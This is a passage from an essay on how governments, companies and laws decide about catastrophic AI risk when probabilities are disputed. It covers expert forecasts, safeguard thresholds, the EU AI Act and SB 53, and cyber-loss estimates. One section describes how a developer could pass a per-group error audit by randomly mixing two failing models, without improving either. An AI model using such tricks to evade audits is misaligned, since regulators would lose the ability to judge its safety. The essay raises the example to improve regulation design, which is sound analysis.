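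Some of FRI's panellists expected warning events to provide the evidence and lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The panel's median forecast was a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI didn't count the order because the models had already been released. But the order shows that a government can act within days once it decides to, which makes waiting somewhat safer.

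Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. MIT argues that under most established risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" and require action. The argument is strong if the 10% is right, but the probabilities used in such frameworks usually come from failure records or engineering models, and MIT's came from asking people.

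### Acting without an agreed number

AI companies have mostly avoided estimating the probability of a disaster by setting thresholds based on what a model can do. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI described this as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

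This resembles the worst-case rule, applied only to whether the model has a dangerous ability. It is sensible when safeguards cost little compared with the loss they would avert. If they cost 1 and would avert a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.1%, so any serious doubt about the model is enough to justify them. But taken literally, "cannot rule out" covers every probability above zero, as with the letter that threatened the licensing authority with enormous losses. The companies must have some level of doubt below which they would release a model without the safeguards, but they haven't published it.

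They also don't give a probability that the safeguards will fail. The company pays for the safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the harm, so the probability of harm at which the safeguards are worth buying will be higher for the company than for the public.

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets an acceptable probability of harm from advanced AI. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and "material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

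The laws most closely resemble the decision rule E-admissibility. A developer may go ahead if some defensible assessment supports its decision, so two developers could publish careful assessments of similar systems and reach opposite conclusions. The laws help by making the assessments easier to criticise, but they don't settle whose probability should be used.

An audit also needs a rule that developers can't evade. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator who can see only a system's test results. The regulator sells licences whose value depends on those results, and wants developers to lose money by entering the market if their systems break the rule and to profit if they don't. They prove that this is possible only if the test-result distributions that break the rule form a credal set. Credal sets elsewhere contain probabilities that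 someone considers reasonable, while this one describes systems that fail the rule, but the mathematics is the same. It requires that any random mixture of two failing systems also fail.

Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 10% for each of two groups of patients. One model has error rates of 0% and 18%, and another has 18% and 0%, so both fail. A developer who assigns each patient to one of the two models with equal probability gets 9% for both groups and passes, without improving either model. The average value of any licence for this mixture is halfway between its values for the two models. If no licence is profitable for either model, none is profitable for the mixture, even though the mixture complies. The regulator must therefore let in a failing model or keep out a compliant system. Many checklists have this flaw, because failing one item means failing the whole list.

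Some researchers are trying to estimate the missing probabilities. In 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, asked experts how much an AI model with a given score on a set of hacking tasks would raise an attacker's chance of success. Multiplying such estimates by the number of attackers and the damage per attack gives an expected loss. A regulator could compare this with the price of a safeguard, as in ordinary expected-loss minimisation. Repeating the calculation with a range of values for each input would show whether the decision depends on a guess.

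Cybercrime is a good subject for this method because there are data on past losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. FRI's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $85 billion, more than either forecast. When the actual figure is available in 2032, analysts can compare it with all three and correct their models. A model of how people might lose control of AI would have the same structure as Carlsmith's estimate, but nobody could estimate its later steps from past data or correct them afterwards.
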